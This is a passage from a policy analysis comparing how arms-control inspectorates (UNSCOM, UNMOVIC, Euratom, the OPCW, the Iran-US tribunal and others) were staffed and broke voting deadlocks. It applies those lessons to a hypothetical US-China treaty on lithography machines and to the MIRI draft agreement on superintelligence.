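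The UN has tried both ways of staffing an inspectorate in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had the formal right to go anywhere at any time, but governments lent it almost all its staff and continued to pay them.

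UNSCOM had little choice at first but to borrow inspectors from governments, because it had no approved budget and relied on donations and frozen Iraqi assets. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the body that later replaced UNSCOM, borrowing let it start almost immediately, and many countries sent their best people at first but less experienced ones later. The same inspectors often weren't available for a follow-up visit, so their replacements spent much of their time learning about sites that colleagues already knew.

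The spying allegations did much more damage. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather information on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration confirmed installing equipment to intercept the security services' coded radio traffic, and said UNSCOM had asked for it. The Washington Post reported that the Americans passed on the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials argued that Iraq alone was to blame because the same services guarded both the weapons and the regime.

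A second story, published in The Washington Post in March and summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, was worse for UNSCOM. The Post reported that in 1996 American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The interception had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM's leaders said they had known nothing about it. The White House declined to comment directly.

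Ake Sellstrom, a Swede who had worked for UNSCOM, thought some individual inspectors had probably been spying too, the NZ Herald reported. He remembered one who made too many copies of documents, and others who visited their embassies at night when they weren't supposed to. His impressions don't prove that anyone was spying, but colleagues who noticed such things would have found it hard to vouch for the whole team.

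Iraq had its own reasons for wanting UNSCOM gone, and it had admitted in the mid-1990s to a programme of concealment and deception. The allegations gave it an excuse that other governments could take seriously. In 1999 a Security Council panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim concluded that the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes was gone. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they were partly judging their own work, but later searches confirmed the conclusion. UNSCOM's borrowed experts could evidently find and destroy weapons, but it lost its credibility, partly through something its leaders say they didn't know about.

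UNSCOM fits neither design exactly. It borrowed its staff from governments, as ABACC does, but it claimed to act for the whole world. An American inspector under a cross-inspection treaty would not claim to. Beijing would assume from the start that she reported to Washington and would guard its fabs accordingly, so a spying scandal would do less damage to trust.

### Inspectors on the UN payroll

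The Amorim panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its head was Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA. His organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) put most staff under Article 100 of the UN Charter. Experts paid by governments could join only in special circumstances and with his express approval.

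The plan also let governments give intelligence to UNMOVIC, through Blix or a single office, but they were to get none back. It allowed "dialogue with providers", so that UNMOVIC could ask for clarification and indicate what interested it. Such questions can reveal a good deal about what an inspector has seen, so governments were bound to learn something from them.

UNMOVIC bought most of its own equipment, which would have made the trick with the antennas harder to repeat. It trained inspectors for several weeks, in Iraqi culture as well as weapons technology, whereas UNSCOM had trained its chief inspectors for three days and everyone else not at all. UNMOVIC's trained inspectors came from more than 50 countries, which, according to UNMOVIC, made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda.

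These changes left UNMOVIC with only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. When inspections began, the people running them and those writing reports in New York competed for the few staff who knew the subject well. UNMOVIC had more than two years to recruit and train people, but only because Iraq refused to let it in.

Iraq admitted the inspectors in November 2002. Arms Control Today's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, by the verification specialist Trevor Findlay, counts 731 inspections at 411 sites in 111 days. Unlike in the 1990s, Iraq didn't keep UNMOVIC out of any site. The American and British forces massing nearby are a simpler explanation for this change than the new staffing rules. Iraq still obstructed private interviews with its scientists and delayed permission for surveillance flights.

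Accusations of spying continued in January 2003, when Saddam Hussein said that the inspectors were doing "intelligence work" by collecting scientists' names and asking about conventional arms, according to CBS News' *Saddam Sees Spies In Disguise*. He offered no specific evidence, and the IAEA rejected the charge. But the Iraqi government seems to have believed the same inspectors when they helped its case. A few weeks later, in a letter carried by ReliefWeb, it answered the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, by citing reports from Blix and the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei.

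Governments still had some influence inside UNSCOM and UNMOVIC. Each body had a panel of commissioners, appointed as individuals, to advise its chairman. Most of UNSCOM's commissioners still echoed their countries' political views, and some of UNMOVIC's expressed national concerns. The commissioners were mainly advisers, although several of UNSCOM's also inspected sites in Iraq, so their conduct is only indirect evidence of how employed staff behave. But it does suggest that a clause requiring staff to act independently of their governments has limited effect.

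UNMOVIC failed to persuade the United States, the audience that mattered most. Critics in and around the administration tried to discredit the inspectors, according to Arms Control Today. UNMOVIC had found no undeclared weapons of mass destruction and had credibly refuted American claims about mobile biological laboratories and drones. But Blix had also listed at least 100 questions Iraq had not answered, so anyone who wanted to doubt Iraq could still quote him. The inspectors had to leave in March 2003, before the invasion. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched for more than six times as long as UNMOVIC had, with relatively free access, and did not overturn UNMOVIC's conclusions.

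UNMOVIC was independent enough to reach a correct but unwelcome conclusion, but it couldn't get Washington to accept it. Iraq also shows the risk of using rivals as judges, because the governments most motivated to find weapons were the ones that wrongly concluded Iraq had them.

UNMOVIC doubts that its powers are a blueprint for later regimes, since they came from a Security Council resolution imposed on a defeated country. The United States and China would have to agree to their inspectors' powers. UNMOVIC's advice on staffing applies more easily to their case. An inspectorate must be independent and be "seen to be totally independent", and staff on loan make it hard to appear independent even if they behave perfectly.

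### Euratom and the charge of self-inspection

Euratom had the opposite problem from UNSCOM. Its inspectors were its own officials, and the governments they inspected were mostly content, but outsiders saw a group of allies checking one another and called it self-inspection. Krige (2015) writes in *Euratom and the IAEA* that this charge also troubled the IAEA for many years, because it had to coexist with a regional body that claimed the right to do the IAEA's job.

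The charge nearly kept an inspection clause out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors in every Euratom country except France, which it accepted as a nuclear power, and it worried most about West Germany. Soviet officials could not accept NATO members being controlled by other NATO members, according to a declassified American memo published by the National Security Archive. West Germany and Italy objected to the IAEA because its inspectors might include Soviet citizens. George Bunn, who negotiated for the United States, says the two countries also had doubts about giving up the right to acquire nuclear weapons some day.

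*Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006) describes how the deputy director of the American arms control agency suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants. Euratom would do the basic inspecting, and the IAEA would periodically check its work. The idea did not persuade West Germany or Italy, and the American draft treaty of 1966 left out inspections altogether.

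In 1967 two Americans and two Soviets kept talking informally in Geneva. Roland Timerbaev, of the Soviet delegation, proposed that countries could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". This wording let Euratom's members negotiate as a group without the treaty naming Euratom. Neither delegation had permission to change its position, so the Americans reported the resulting text to Washington as a Soviet draft, and the Soviets agreed to report it to Moscow as an American one. The text went to the Geneva disarmament conference, with some changes, in January 1968.

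The details took another five years. *The Text of the Agreement* (IAEA, 1973) requires the IAEA to verify Euratom's findings, and its checks must include "independent measurements and observations". If the IAEA's Board concludes that the agency can't rule out diversion of material, it can report this to the UN. That answered the Soviet complaint, since a suspicious government no longer had to take Euratom's word. Euratom's members also gained the right to approve each inspector the IAEA sends them, so West Germany could object to a Soviet one, although repeated refusals would go to the Board.

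The drawback was duplicated work. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, reports that the 1992 partnership cut the IAEA's inspections in these countries by nearly a quarter. So for about fifteen years, a good part of the IAEA's effort there had gone into being visibly present. The duplication may still have been worthwhile, because by 1977 outsiders could check Euratom's findings, even if those findings were, as far as anyone knows, no more accurate than in 1967.

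A US-China inspectorate would face versions of this charge too. If the United States and China were its only members, other countries might suspect them of overlooking each other's excess machines. If the Netherlands and Japan joined, Beijing could complain, much as Moscow did, that American allies were inspecting America. And because chipmaking has no equivalent of the IAEA, negotiators would have to create both the inspectorate and an outside body to check its work.

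### What an accusation is worth

This example compares an eager inspector with a cautious one, using assumed numbers because nobody has measured the real rates. Suppose each inspected fab has a 5 percent chance of being in violation. A rival's team detects 80 percent of violations but also accuses 10 percent of compliant fabs. A mixed team, in which an American and a Chinese inspector must both sign any accusation, reports only 40 percent of violations, because one of the two often refuses to sign, but it accuses just 0.5 percent of compliant fabs.

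Now imagine 1,000 inspections, 50 of them at fabs with a violation and 950 at fabs without one.

| | Rival's team | Two-signature team |
|---|---|---|
| Violations reported | 40 | 20 |
| Violations missed | 10 | 30 |
| False accusations | 95 | about 5 |
| Chance of a violation after an accusation | about 30% | about 81% |
| Chance of a violation after a clean report | about 1.2% | about 3.1% |

The rival's team makes 135 accusations, of which 40, or about 30 percent, are true. It catches most violations, but compliant fabs are so much more common than violating ones that even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. The two-signature team makes about 25 accusations, of which 20 are true. Its clean reports are less reliable, because 30 of the about 975 fabs it clears have a violation, compared with 10 of the 865 that the rival's team clears.

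Replacing the two-signature team with the rival's would catch 20 more violations and add about 90 false accusations, or between four and five for each extra violation caught. That is worthwhile if an accusation leads to a second visit, because finding a hidden machine justifies a few wasted trips. But if an accusation leads to sanctions or the end of the treaty, the rival's team would probably destroy the agreement within a year or two.

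The same arithmetic helps explain why governments that start with different suspicions read the same report so differently. A senator who thought there was a 30 percent chance of cheating would put it at 77 percent after the rival's accusation. A neutral government that started at 1 percent would only reach about 7 percent. If the accusation carried both signatures, that government would reach 45 percent, enough to make it ask questions.

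They may also disagree about how reliable the inspectors are. If Beijing believes that American teams accuse innocent fabs 40 percent of the time, an American accusation should raise its estimate of the chance of cheating only from 5 percent to just under 10 percent. Distrust can also make clean reports less informative. If outsiders suspect that Washington keeps quiet about half of the violations its team finds in return for concessions, a clean report from that team leaves a 3.4 percent chance of cheating, slightly higher than after a clean report from the two-signature team. The big advantage of a rival's inspectors is that their clean reports are informative, and it lasts only as long as people believe that the rival doesn't trade violations away.

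The two-signature team is a pessimistic model of a standing staff because it assumes that all inspectors stay loyal to their home governments. An inspectorate with independent staff might detect 70 percent of violations with a false accusation rate of 2 percent. The chance of a violation would then be 65 percent after an accusation and 1.6 percent after a clean report, a better combination than either team offers. But each government would have to trust the staff enough to let one inspector sign alone, and a government that expects the other side's nationals to take orders from home will insist on the second signature.

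## How can a body with two equal members decide, and what breaks a tie?

A rule that requires both sides' signatures gives each side a veto over every accusation, as does any commission where two governments have equal votes and the members follow instructions from home. ABACC's four-member Commission has this weakness in its rules, though nothing has exposed it yet. But an American-Chinese commission might have to rule on an accusation of cheating in its first year.

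How much a veto matters depends on whether the commission is approving inspectors, opening an inspection, making a finding or imposing a consequence.

### What a veto does to each act

Vetoing a single inspector does little damage. If China turns down one American engineer, the United States can propose another, and inspections continue with the people already on the list. But repeated vetoes can gradually weaken inspections, for example if a government rejects everyone who understands immersion optics. Negotiators could cap the number of rejections and keep existing inspectors on the list until the commission agrees on replacements.

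A veto over opening an inspection does more harm, because a machine can be moved while the commission argues. The Korean commission gave the host such a veto and never inspected anything. Governments have a legitimate reason to want one, since a rival could use visits to study a production line or harass a company. But a limit on the number of visits addresses most of that concern without a vote.

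If a tie blocks a finding, each government can still judge compliance for itself, provided that both receive the inspectors' report. The INF Treaty operated without joint findings. The lack of an official finding would mainly hurt third countries. If the United States asked the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing a Chinese fab, the Dutch would have only the American and Chinese opinions to go on.

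No government will vote to punish itself, so if each side can veto penalties, the body will never impose one. Either government can still respond to the other alone, by suspending its own obligations or tightening export controls. The greater danger is that a government with no hope of an agreed penalty will retaliate on suspicion alone.

If negotiators could remove the veto from only one of the four acts, opening an inspection would be the obvious choice, because without a visit the commission has no facts on which to base a finding or a penalty.

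### The arithmetic

If each side has *k* seats and nobody else votes, a majority requires *k* + 1 of the 2*k* votes, one more than either side has. With two seats each, a side needs three votes out of four, and with ten seats each, it needs 11 out of 20, so it is one vote short in both cases.

If *n* neutral members join two sides with *k* seats each, a majority is more than half of 2*k* + *n*, or more than *k* + *n*/2. A side that votes as a bloc already has *k* votes, so it must win more than half of the neutrals, whatever the value of *k*.

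| Seats per side | Neutrals | Votes for a majority | Neutrals a side must win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 of 4 | Impossible |
| 3 | 0 | 4 of 6 | Impossible |
| 3 | 1 | 4 of 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 of 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 of 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 12 of 23 | 2 |

An even number of neutrals makes a tie possible again, and so can abstentions. If the rule requires five votes out of nine and two of the three neutrals abstain, neither side can get more than four. If it requires only a majority of those voting, the remaining neutral decides the outcome.

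Adding neutrals also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that each neutral independently has an 80 percent chance of recognising a real violation. A majority of three would recognise it about 90 percent of the time. But if fear of American or Chinese retaliation cut each neutral's chance to 40 percent, a majority would recognise it only about 35 percent of the time, which is less than the 40 percent chance of one neutral deciding alone.

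The European Commission, which runs Euratom's inspections, decides by a majority of its 27 members, one from each EU country. Fourteen votes are enough, so the commissioner from an inspected country can be outvoted. This works because most commissioners come from countries with no direct stake in the case. A body with two members has no uninvolved majority, so under the same rule they would tie whenever they disagreed. Adding the Netherlands and Japan would make majorities possible, but China would expect to lose every important vote by three to one.

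A rotating chair with a casting vote would also break ties. But if an American chaired the commission one year and a Chinese official the next, each government would win every dispute in its own year. A government suspected of a violation would only have to delay the case until its own official became chair.

### Neutral members: Iran and the United States

In January 1981, when they had no diplomatic relations, Iran and the United States agreed to let neutrals outvote them. Iran had been holding 52 Americans hostage, and the United States had frozen Iranian assets. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which came out of the settlement, Algeria acted as go-between and recorded each government's promises.

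The Government of Algeria's *Claims Settlement Declaration* (1981) gives the tribunal nine members. Each government appoints three, and those six choose three neutral members by mutual agreement. The president, who is one of the neutral members, can send a case to a panel of one member appointed by each government and one neutral member, whose vote can decide the case.

The six could easily have deadlocked over who counted as neutral. If they can't agree, either government can ask an outside appointing authority to choose. If that authority resigns, the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration can designate another. So neither government can keep the neutral seats empty by refusing every candidate.

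The tribunal has disposed of more than 3,900 cases, through wars, sanctions and several changes of government on both sides. Early on, in 1984, two of the Iranian members physically attacked a neutral Swedish member, Nils Mangård. The tribunal suspended its work for a time, and Iran eventually replaced both men. Members still disagree sharply. In an opinion published by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2020), a dissenter accused the majority of misreading one of the tribunal's earlier awards. The majority's award stood anyway, but it would have failed in a body that needed both sides to agree.

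The date of that opinion also shows how slow the tribunal can be, since it was still dealing with the consequences of 1981. Such a delay is tolerable when settling old debts, but a missing lithography machine would require a much faster decision.

The tribunal also had an advantage that inspectors would lack. Its awards are enforceable in the courts of any nation, and the settlement set aside $1 billion of the frozen Iranian money in an account to pay successful American claimants. Iran had to replenish the account when it fell below $500 million. Some of the cases concerned American arms sales to Iran, but the tribunal had to decide only who owed what, which did not require either country to open a military base.

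### Equal commissioners: the United States and Canada

The International Joint Commission, which deals with dams, diversions and disputes over shared rivers and lakes, has three American and three Canadian members and no neutrals. Under the *Boundary Waters Treaty* of 1909, each commissioner promises in a signed declaration to act impartially, although their governments pay their salaries. A majority can decide, so one commissioner who sides with the other country's three can break a tie.

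The effect of an even split among the commissioners depends on the type of case. A dam that would raise the water level across the border needs the commission's approval. If the commissioners tie, each side reports to its own government, and the builder has no permission unless the two governments reach an agreement, which they then try to do.

The governments can also ask the commission to study a problem, but then its reports are only advice. A third procedure, in Article X, produces binding decisions. Both governments must agree to refer the case, and the US Senate must consent. If the commissioners tie, the case goes to an umpire, whose decision is final.

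The treaty's method for choosing the umpire comes from the Hague Convention of 1907. The two governments first try to agree on a third country to make the choice. If they can't, each names a different country, and those two countries try to choose the umpire together. If the two countries can't agree either, each puts forward two candidates and the parties draw lots, which may not pick the best umpire but always produces one.

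The commissioners have rarely divided along national lines, which is good evidence that equal commissioners can behave impartially when the countries are friendly and the subject is water. The umpire, however, is untested, because the two governments have never used Article X. Beijing would also be quick to replace a Chinese commissioner who voted to confirm an American accusation against SMIC.

The rule on dams would be easier to adapt. A lithography treaty could require approval before a fab upgraded a machine or moved it to another site. In a tie, the change would not go ahead, so the government that wanted it would have a reason to compromise. But each side could block every such change at the other's fabs by always voting no, so the rule would have to cover only a short list of changes.

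### Inspection unless a large majority objects

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member can veto the opening of an inspection. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that the request is in order and sends a team, notifying the host at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country.

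The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and if at least 31 members, three-quarters of the full Council, vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and any nine of them can let the inspection go ahead by not voting to stop it.

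The host still has some protection. It can shield sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, and it has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to negotiate how much the inspectors may see inside the site. It can turn away an observer from the accusing state, although the final report must record the refusal. The Council reviews that report and can consider making the accuser pay if the request was abusive. Any finding of a violation needs the Council's agreement, so the default rule applies only to starting the inspection.

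No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the treaty took effect in 1997 and states have often accused others of violating it. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have demanded an inspection instead.

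Sudan is the latest example. In April 2025 the United States concluded that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) called on members to support a challenge inspection. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the American ambassador asked Sudan at the Council's July 2026 session to give the OPCW unhindered access. Sudan said it had already invited American experts to investigate and had received no answer. In September, The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) reported that several countries had asked Sudan for clarification, a milder step than the inspection that any of them, or the United States, could have demanded.

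The reluctance probably has political causes. The accuser has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a source, and an inspection that finds nothing strengthens the suspect's case. Washington and Moscow, by contrast, used their full New START inspection quotas for nine years, perhaps because those visits didn't require an accusation.

In a body with only two members, the OPCW's rule that the accuser and the accused step aside would leave nobody to stop an abusive request, so every request would go ahead. The treaty would then need either an annual limit on requests or three neutral members who could stop an inspection only if all three agreed.

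### Adoption unless everyone objects

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a similar default for rulings. Under the trade agreement it replaced, a panel's ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the loser. *Arrested Norm Development* recounts that in 1988 the European Economic Community conceded that letting a party veto a ruling might seem "illogical". The United States, frustrated by blocked cases, threatened unilateral trade sanctions.

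Since 1995, WTO members have had to adopt a ruling within 60 days unless a party appeals or every member agrees to reject it. Rejection therefore needs the winner's agreement, which makes adoption almost automatic. The same rule applies to setting up a panel and to authorising the winner to retaliate, so three of the four acts are no longer subject to a veto.

The WTO kept each member's veto over appointments to its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. Its dispute rules require consensus for decisions unless they make an exception, and they make none for these appointments. The United States blocked new members until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case. A government that loses a dispute can now halt the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

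In 2020, the Office of the US Trade Representative set out the American case against the WTO's Appellate Body. Among other complaints, it said that the body had repeatedly ignored its 90-day deadline, which it had generally met before 2011. That complaint had some basis, but the American veto over appointments eventually also disabled the procedure for findings and penalties.

This makes the veto over inspectors look much more serious for a lithography body. If China could block every new American inspector, or the United States every new Chinese one, the list of inspectors would shrink as people retired, and even an unrestricted right to open inspections would be of little use without anyone to carry them out. The Iran-US tribunal's outside appointing authority is a better model for filling posts than the WTO's consensus rule.

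Under adoption by default, a ruling takes effect unless both members vote to reject it. Every ruling would therefore take effect, because the winning side would never vote against it. The difficulty would be finding someone both sides trust to write the ruling. The WTO's version of this rule also depends on neutral people, since its panellists come from countries outside the dispute.

### Deadlines and five votes: the Iran nuclear deal

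The 2015 Iran nuclear deal combined a majority vote with a deadline. Its Joint Commission had eight participants: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the EU, China and Russia. *Annex IV* of the deal gave each participant one vote and generally required consensus, but five of the eight votes were enough to settle disputes over access to suspicious sites.

If the IAEA wanted to enter an undeclared site, it first gave Iran its reasons and asked for an explanation. Once it formally requested access, the two sides had 14 days to agree. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide, and Iran had three more to carry out the decision, making 24 in all. According to Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*, this mechanism would have lasted 15 years.

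NIAC's *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, from an Iranian-American advocacy group that supported the deal, pointed out that the United States and the Europeans together held five of the commission's eight votes. The Algemeiner's critical article, *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal*, objected that the exchange before the formal request had no time limit and that further rounds of dispute could follow the 24 days. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted that the commission would only "advise" on the means of access, although the deal expected Iran to act on the advice.

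The majority disappeared when the United States left the deal in 2018, because the Europeans had only four votes and the rule still required five. They would have needed Russia, China or Iran to join them. The commission is not known to have ever used a vote to force access to a site.

The deal also had a default rule for consequences, known as snapback. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), any state in the deal could notify the Council that another had seriously failed to keep its commitments. The UN's sanctions on Iran would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Permanent members can normally veto sanctions, but vetoing this resolution would restore them, so neither Russia nor China could protect Iran with a veto.

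The snapback rule was carefully drafted, but countries still disputed who could use it. In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger snapback, and almost every other Council member replied that it no longer had the right. The Europeans had started the deal's own dispute procedure that January. Its first stage had a 15-day limit, but this didn't force a decision because the parties could agree to postpone it. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the Europeans extended the discussion within ten days and then, in February, extended it indefinitely.

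Snapback was due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. In June of that year, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback by notifying the Council. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned a month after the notification.

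The default rule worked as its drafters intended, but Russia and China joined Iran in calling the result invalid, and in October all three treated the whole resolution as expired. The renewed sanctions also didn't get inspectors back into the bombed enrichment plants that year. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat snapback as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, so using snapback to enforce the agreement was always likely to end it.

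### When a party stops obeying

A deadlock is a procedural problem when both sides attend, vote and accept that the rules bind them, but neither has a majority. A party that stops obeying the rules, as Russia did with New START, creates a different problem.

| Remedy | Veto it removes | If the loser still refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral members (Iran-US tribunal) | Findings and awards of money | Winners can collect from set-aside funds or through foreign courts |
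| Umpire (US-Canada commission) | Findings, if both governments refer the case | Only diplomacy remains |
| Inspection by default (chemical weapons treaty) | Opening an inspection | The refusal is a clear breach, and other states decide how to respond |
| Adoption by default (WTO) | Opening a case, findings and consequences | The winner may retaliate in trade |
| Deadline and five votes (Iran deal) | Opening an inspection | A participating state can bring back UN sanctions |

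Neutral members, umpires, majority votes, deadlines and inspection by default help resolve a deadlock only if both countries follow the rules. Inspection by default also makes a breach easier for other governments to recognise, because a host that refuses entry after the deadline can't claim to be waiting for a vote.

Remedies that still have some force against a party that refuses to comply depend on something valuable outside its control, such as frozen money, access to a market or relief from sanctions. A deposit would have to be enormous to deter the United States or China. On the earlier upper estimate, one immersion machine could yield 370,000 AI chips a year, worth about $1.9 billion at an assumed $5,000 each. That is nearly twice the sum originally set aside for American claimants against Iran. Neither government would put such a deposit where the other could easily seize it, and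 they share no court like Euratom's that could order payment.

A government can also cripple an inspectorate by not paying its dues, which breaks no voting rule. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because of unpaid American dues, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. If two members split the costs equally, as the United States and Canada do for their commission's joint expenses, a default by either would remove half the budget. Paying several years in advance would reduce the harm.

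Organisations with many members can keep making decisions without a difficult one. Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session* reports that Russia failed for the third time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, this time for 2026 to 2028. The Council can still meet, but a commission made up of only the United States and China can't if China is absent.

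### What great powers have accepted

None of these five bodies is an example of two great powers letting outsiders make binding decisions about their national security. The Iran-US tribunal awards money, and the US-Canada commission deals mainly with water. In the Iran deal, the great powers accepted majority voting on access to Iranian sites, not their own. The resolution endorsing it states that the deal sets no precedent for any other country.

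The United States maintains that the WTO has no right to review its national security measures. In December 2022, days after WTO panels had rejected the security argument for American steel tariffs, China filed a complaint against American export controls on chips, which cover much the same technology as a lithography treaty would. The United States again answered that the WTO had no right to review them.

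Both governments have also rejected neutral judges in cases that touched their security. The United States withdrew from a case that Nicaragua had brought against it at the International Court of Justice, lost it in 1986, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the ruling. China refused to take part in the Philippines' case over the South China Sea and dismissed the tribunal's 2016 ruling as void.

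Great powers have accepted an automatic right to inspect. Under the INF Treaty and New START, Washington and Moscow could each make an agreed number of visits without a commission's approval, and each then judged the results for itself. The United States, Russia and China have all accepted challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. These go further in principle because they can take place anywhere, but none of the three has ever had to host one.

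The best exception dates from October 1904, when Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain and Russia came close to war but agreed instead to an inquiry by five admirals, one from each of their navies and three from France, the United States and Austria-Hungary. The majority found that the Russians had no justification for opening fire, and Russia paid compensation. Two great powers had let neutrals outvote them on a military question, but the inquiry covered only one night at sea, and neither country had to let anyone inspect its naval bases.

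## What do proposals for AI treaties choose, and can the designs be combined?

Most people who write about AI treaties assume that a new institution would do the inspecting, but the most detailed draft leaves the important decisions to Washington and Beijing. That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Under its fifteen articles, the two countries would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will to sign it doesn't exist yet. Most of the text concerns AI chips and model training, but it also covers the machines that make the chips.

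### Two governments, two vetoes

Article III of the MIRI draft creates an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The Council oversees a Coalition Technical Body, whose director-general serves a four-year term and can serve a second if the Council agrees. The technical body sets standards, collects declarations and coordinates inspections, but the two governments supply many of the inspectors. For example, before a medium-sized training run can start, inspectors representing each country must be at the site and approve the run in writing. Both governments also run their own verification programmes, built on their intelligence services, and the technical body must pass them everything it learns, unfiltered.

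So the draft is mostly cross-inspection with a shared office. Council decisions need consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The effect of a disagreement depends on its subject.

| Act | If Washington and Beijing disagree |
|---|---|
| Approving a medium-sized training run | The run doesn't start |
| Selling or moving a lithography machine | The machine stays where it is |
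| Tightening a limit in an emergency | The director-general's change lapses after 30 days |
| Opening a challenge inspection | Nobody goes in |
| Finding a violation | There is no finding |
| Sabotaging or bombing a data centre | Either can go ahead alone |

The row on findings is an inference, because the draft requires consensus for "proactive" decisions without defining the word. The last row comes from Article XII, which lets a country with credible evidence of a serious violation take "Protective Actions", up to military strikes. A country with such evidence would therefore need its rival's consent to inspect a building, but not to attack it. Scher and colleagues call force a last resort and expect sanctions and diplomacy first. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but the country that took it would have a veto there too.

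Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its default rule by requiring consensus, so the suspected country alone can stop an inspection. The draft already protects the host against harassment by limiting challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. Negotiators could keep that limit and drop the consensus requirement.

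The rest of the procedure would suit lithography well. Once the Council approves an inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from another party may watch the site and search any vehicle that leaves, so a fab would struggle to get a DUV machine out unseen. The inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the team. That could become another veto, though the technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors ready.

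### What the draft does with lithography machines

The draft's definition of chip-making equipment includes lithography machines. Under Article VI, sales of AI chips between members are presumed approved, but every transfer of chip-making equipment needs the Council's consensus, even inside one country. Scher and colleagues explain that the rule is stricter for equipment because a country could join, build up its chip industry and then leave with machines that would keep producing for many years, whereas a chip is useful for a few years.

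Read literally, the rule would let China stop Intel from moving a machine from Oregon to Arizona. If the Netherlands joined the coalition, China could also block ASML's sales to Intel, and the United States could block ASML's sales to SMIC. A tie would at least favour restraint, because no machine would move. But neither government is likely to give the other that much control over its chip industry, so a real treaty would probably have to exempt routine replacements.

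Article VI also requires a plant to stop making AI chips if monitoring there is not feasible or not in place. This is a useful default, because a host that keeps inspectors out loses production. Restarting is difficult, because the technical body has to declare the monitoring acceptable and either government can veto the declaration. The United States could therefore keep an SMIC fab closed after SMIC had done everything the inspectors asked.

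The draft says much less about counting lithography machines. Article V requires each country to register its large clusters of AI chips, with serial numbers where available, within 120 days and to update the register every 90 days. The draft has no equivalent register for lithography machines and leaves the monitoring methods for fabs to an unwritten annex. A country that withdraws must give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

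They point to a nuclear precedent for Taiwan, which neither the United States nor China could easily bring in as a member. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC's fabs, if Beijing accepted it.

### Everyone cites the IAEA

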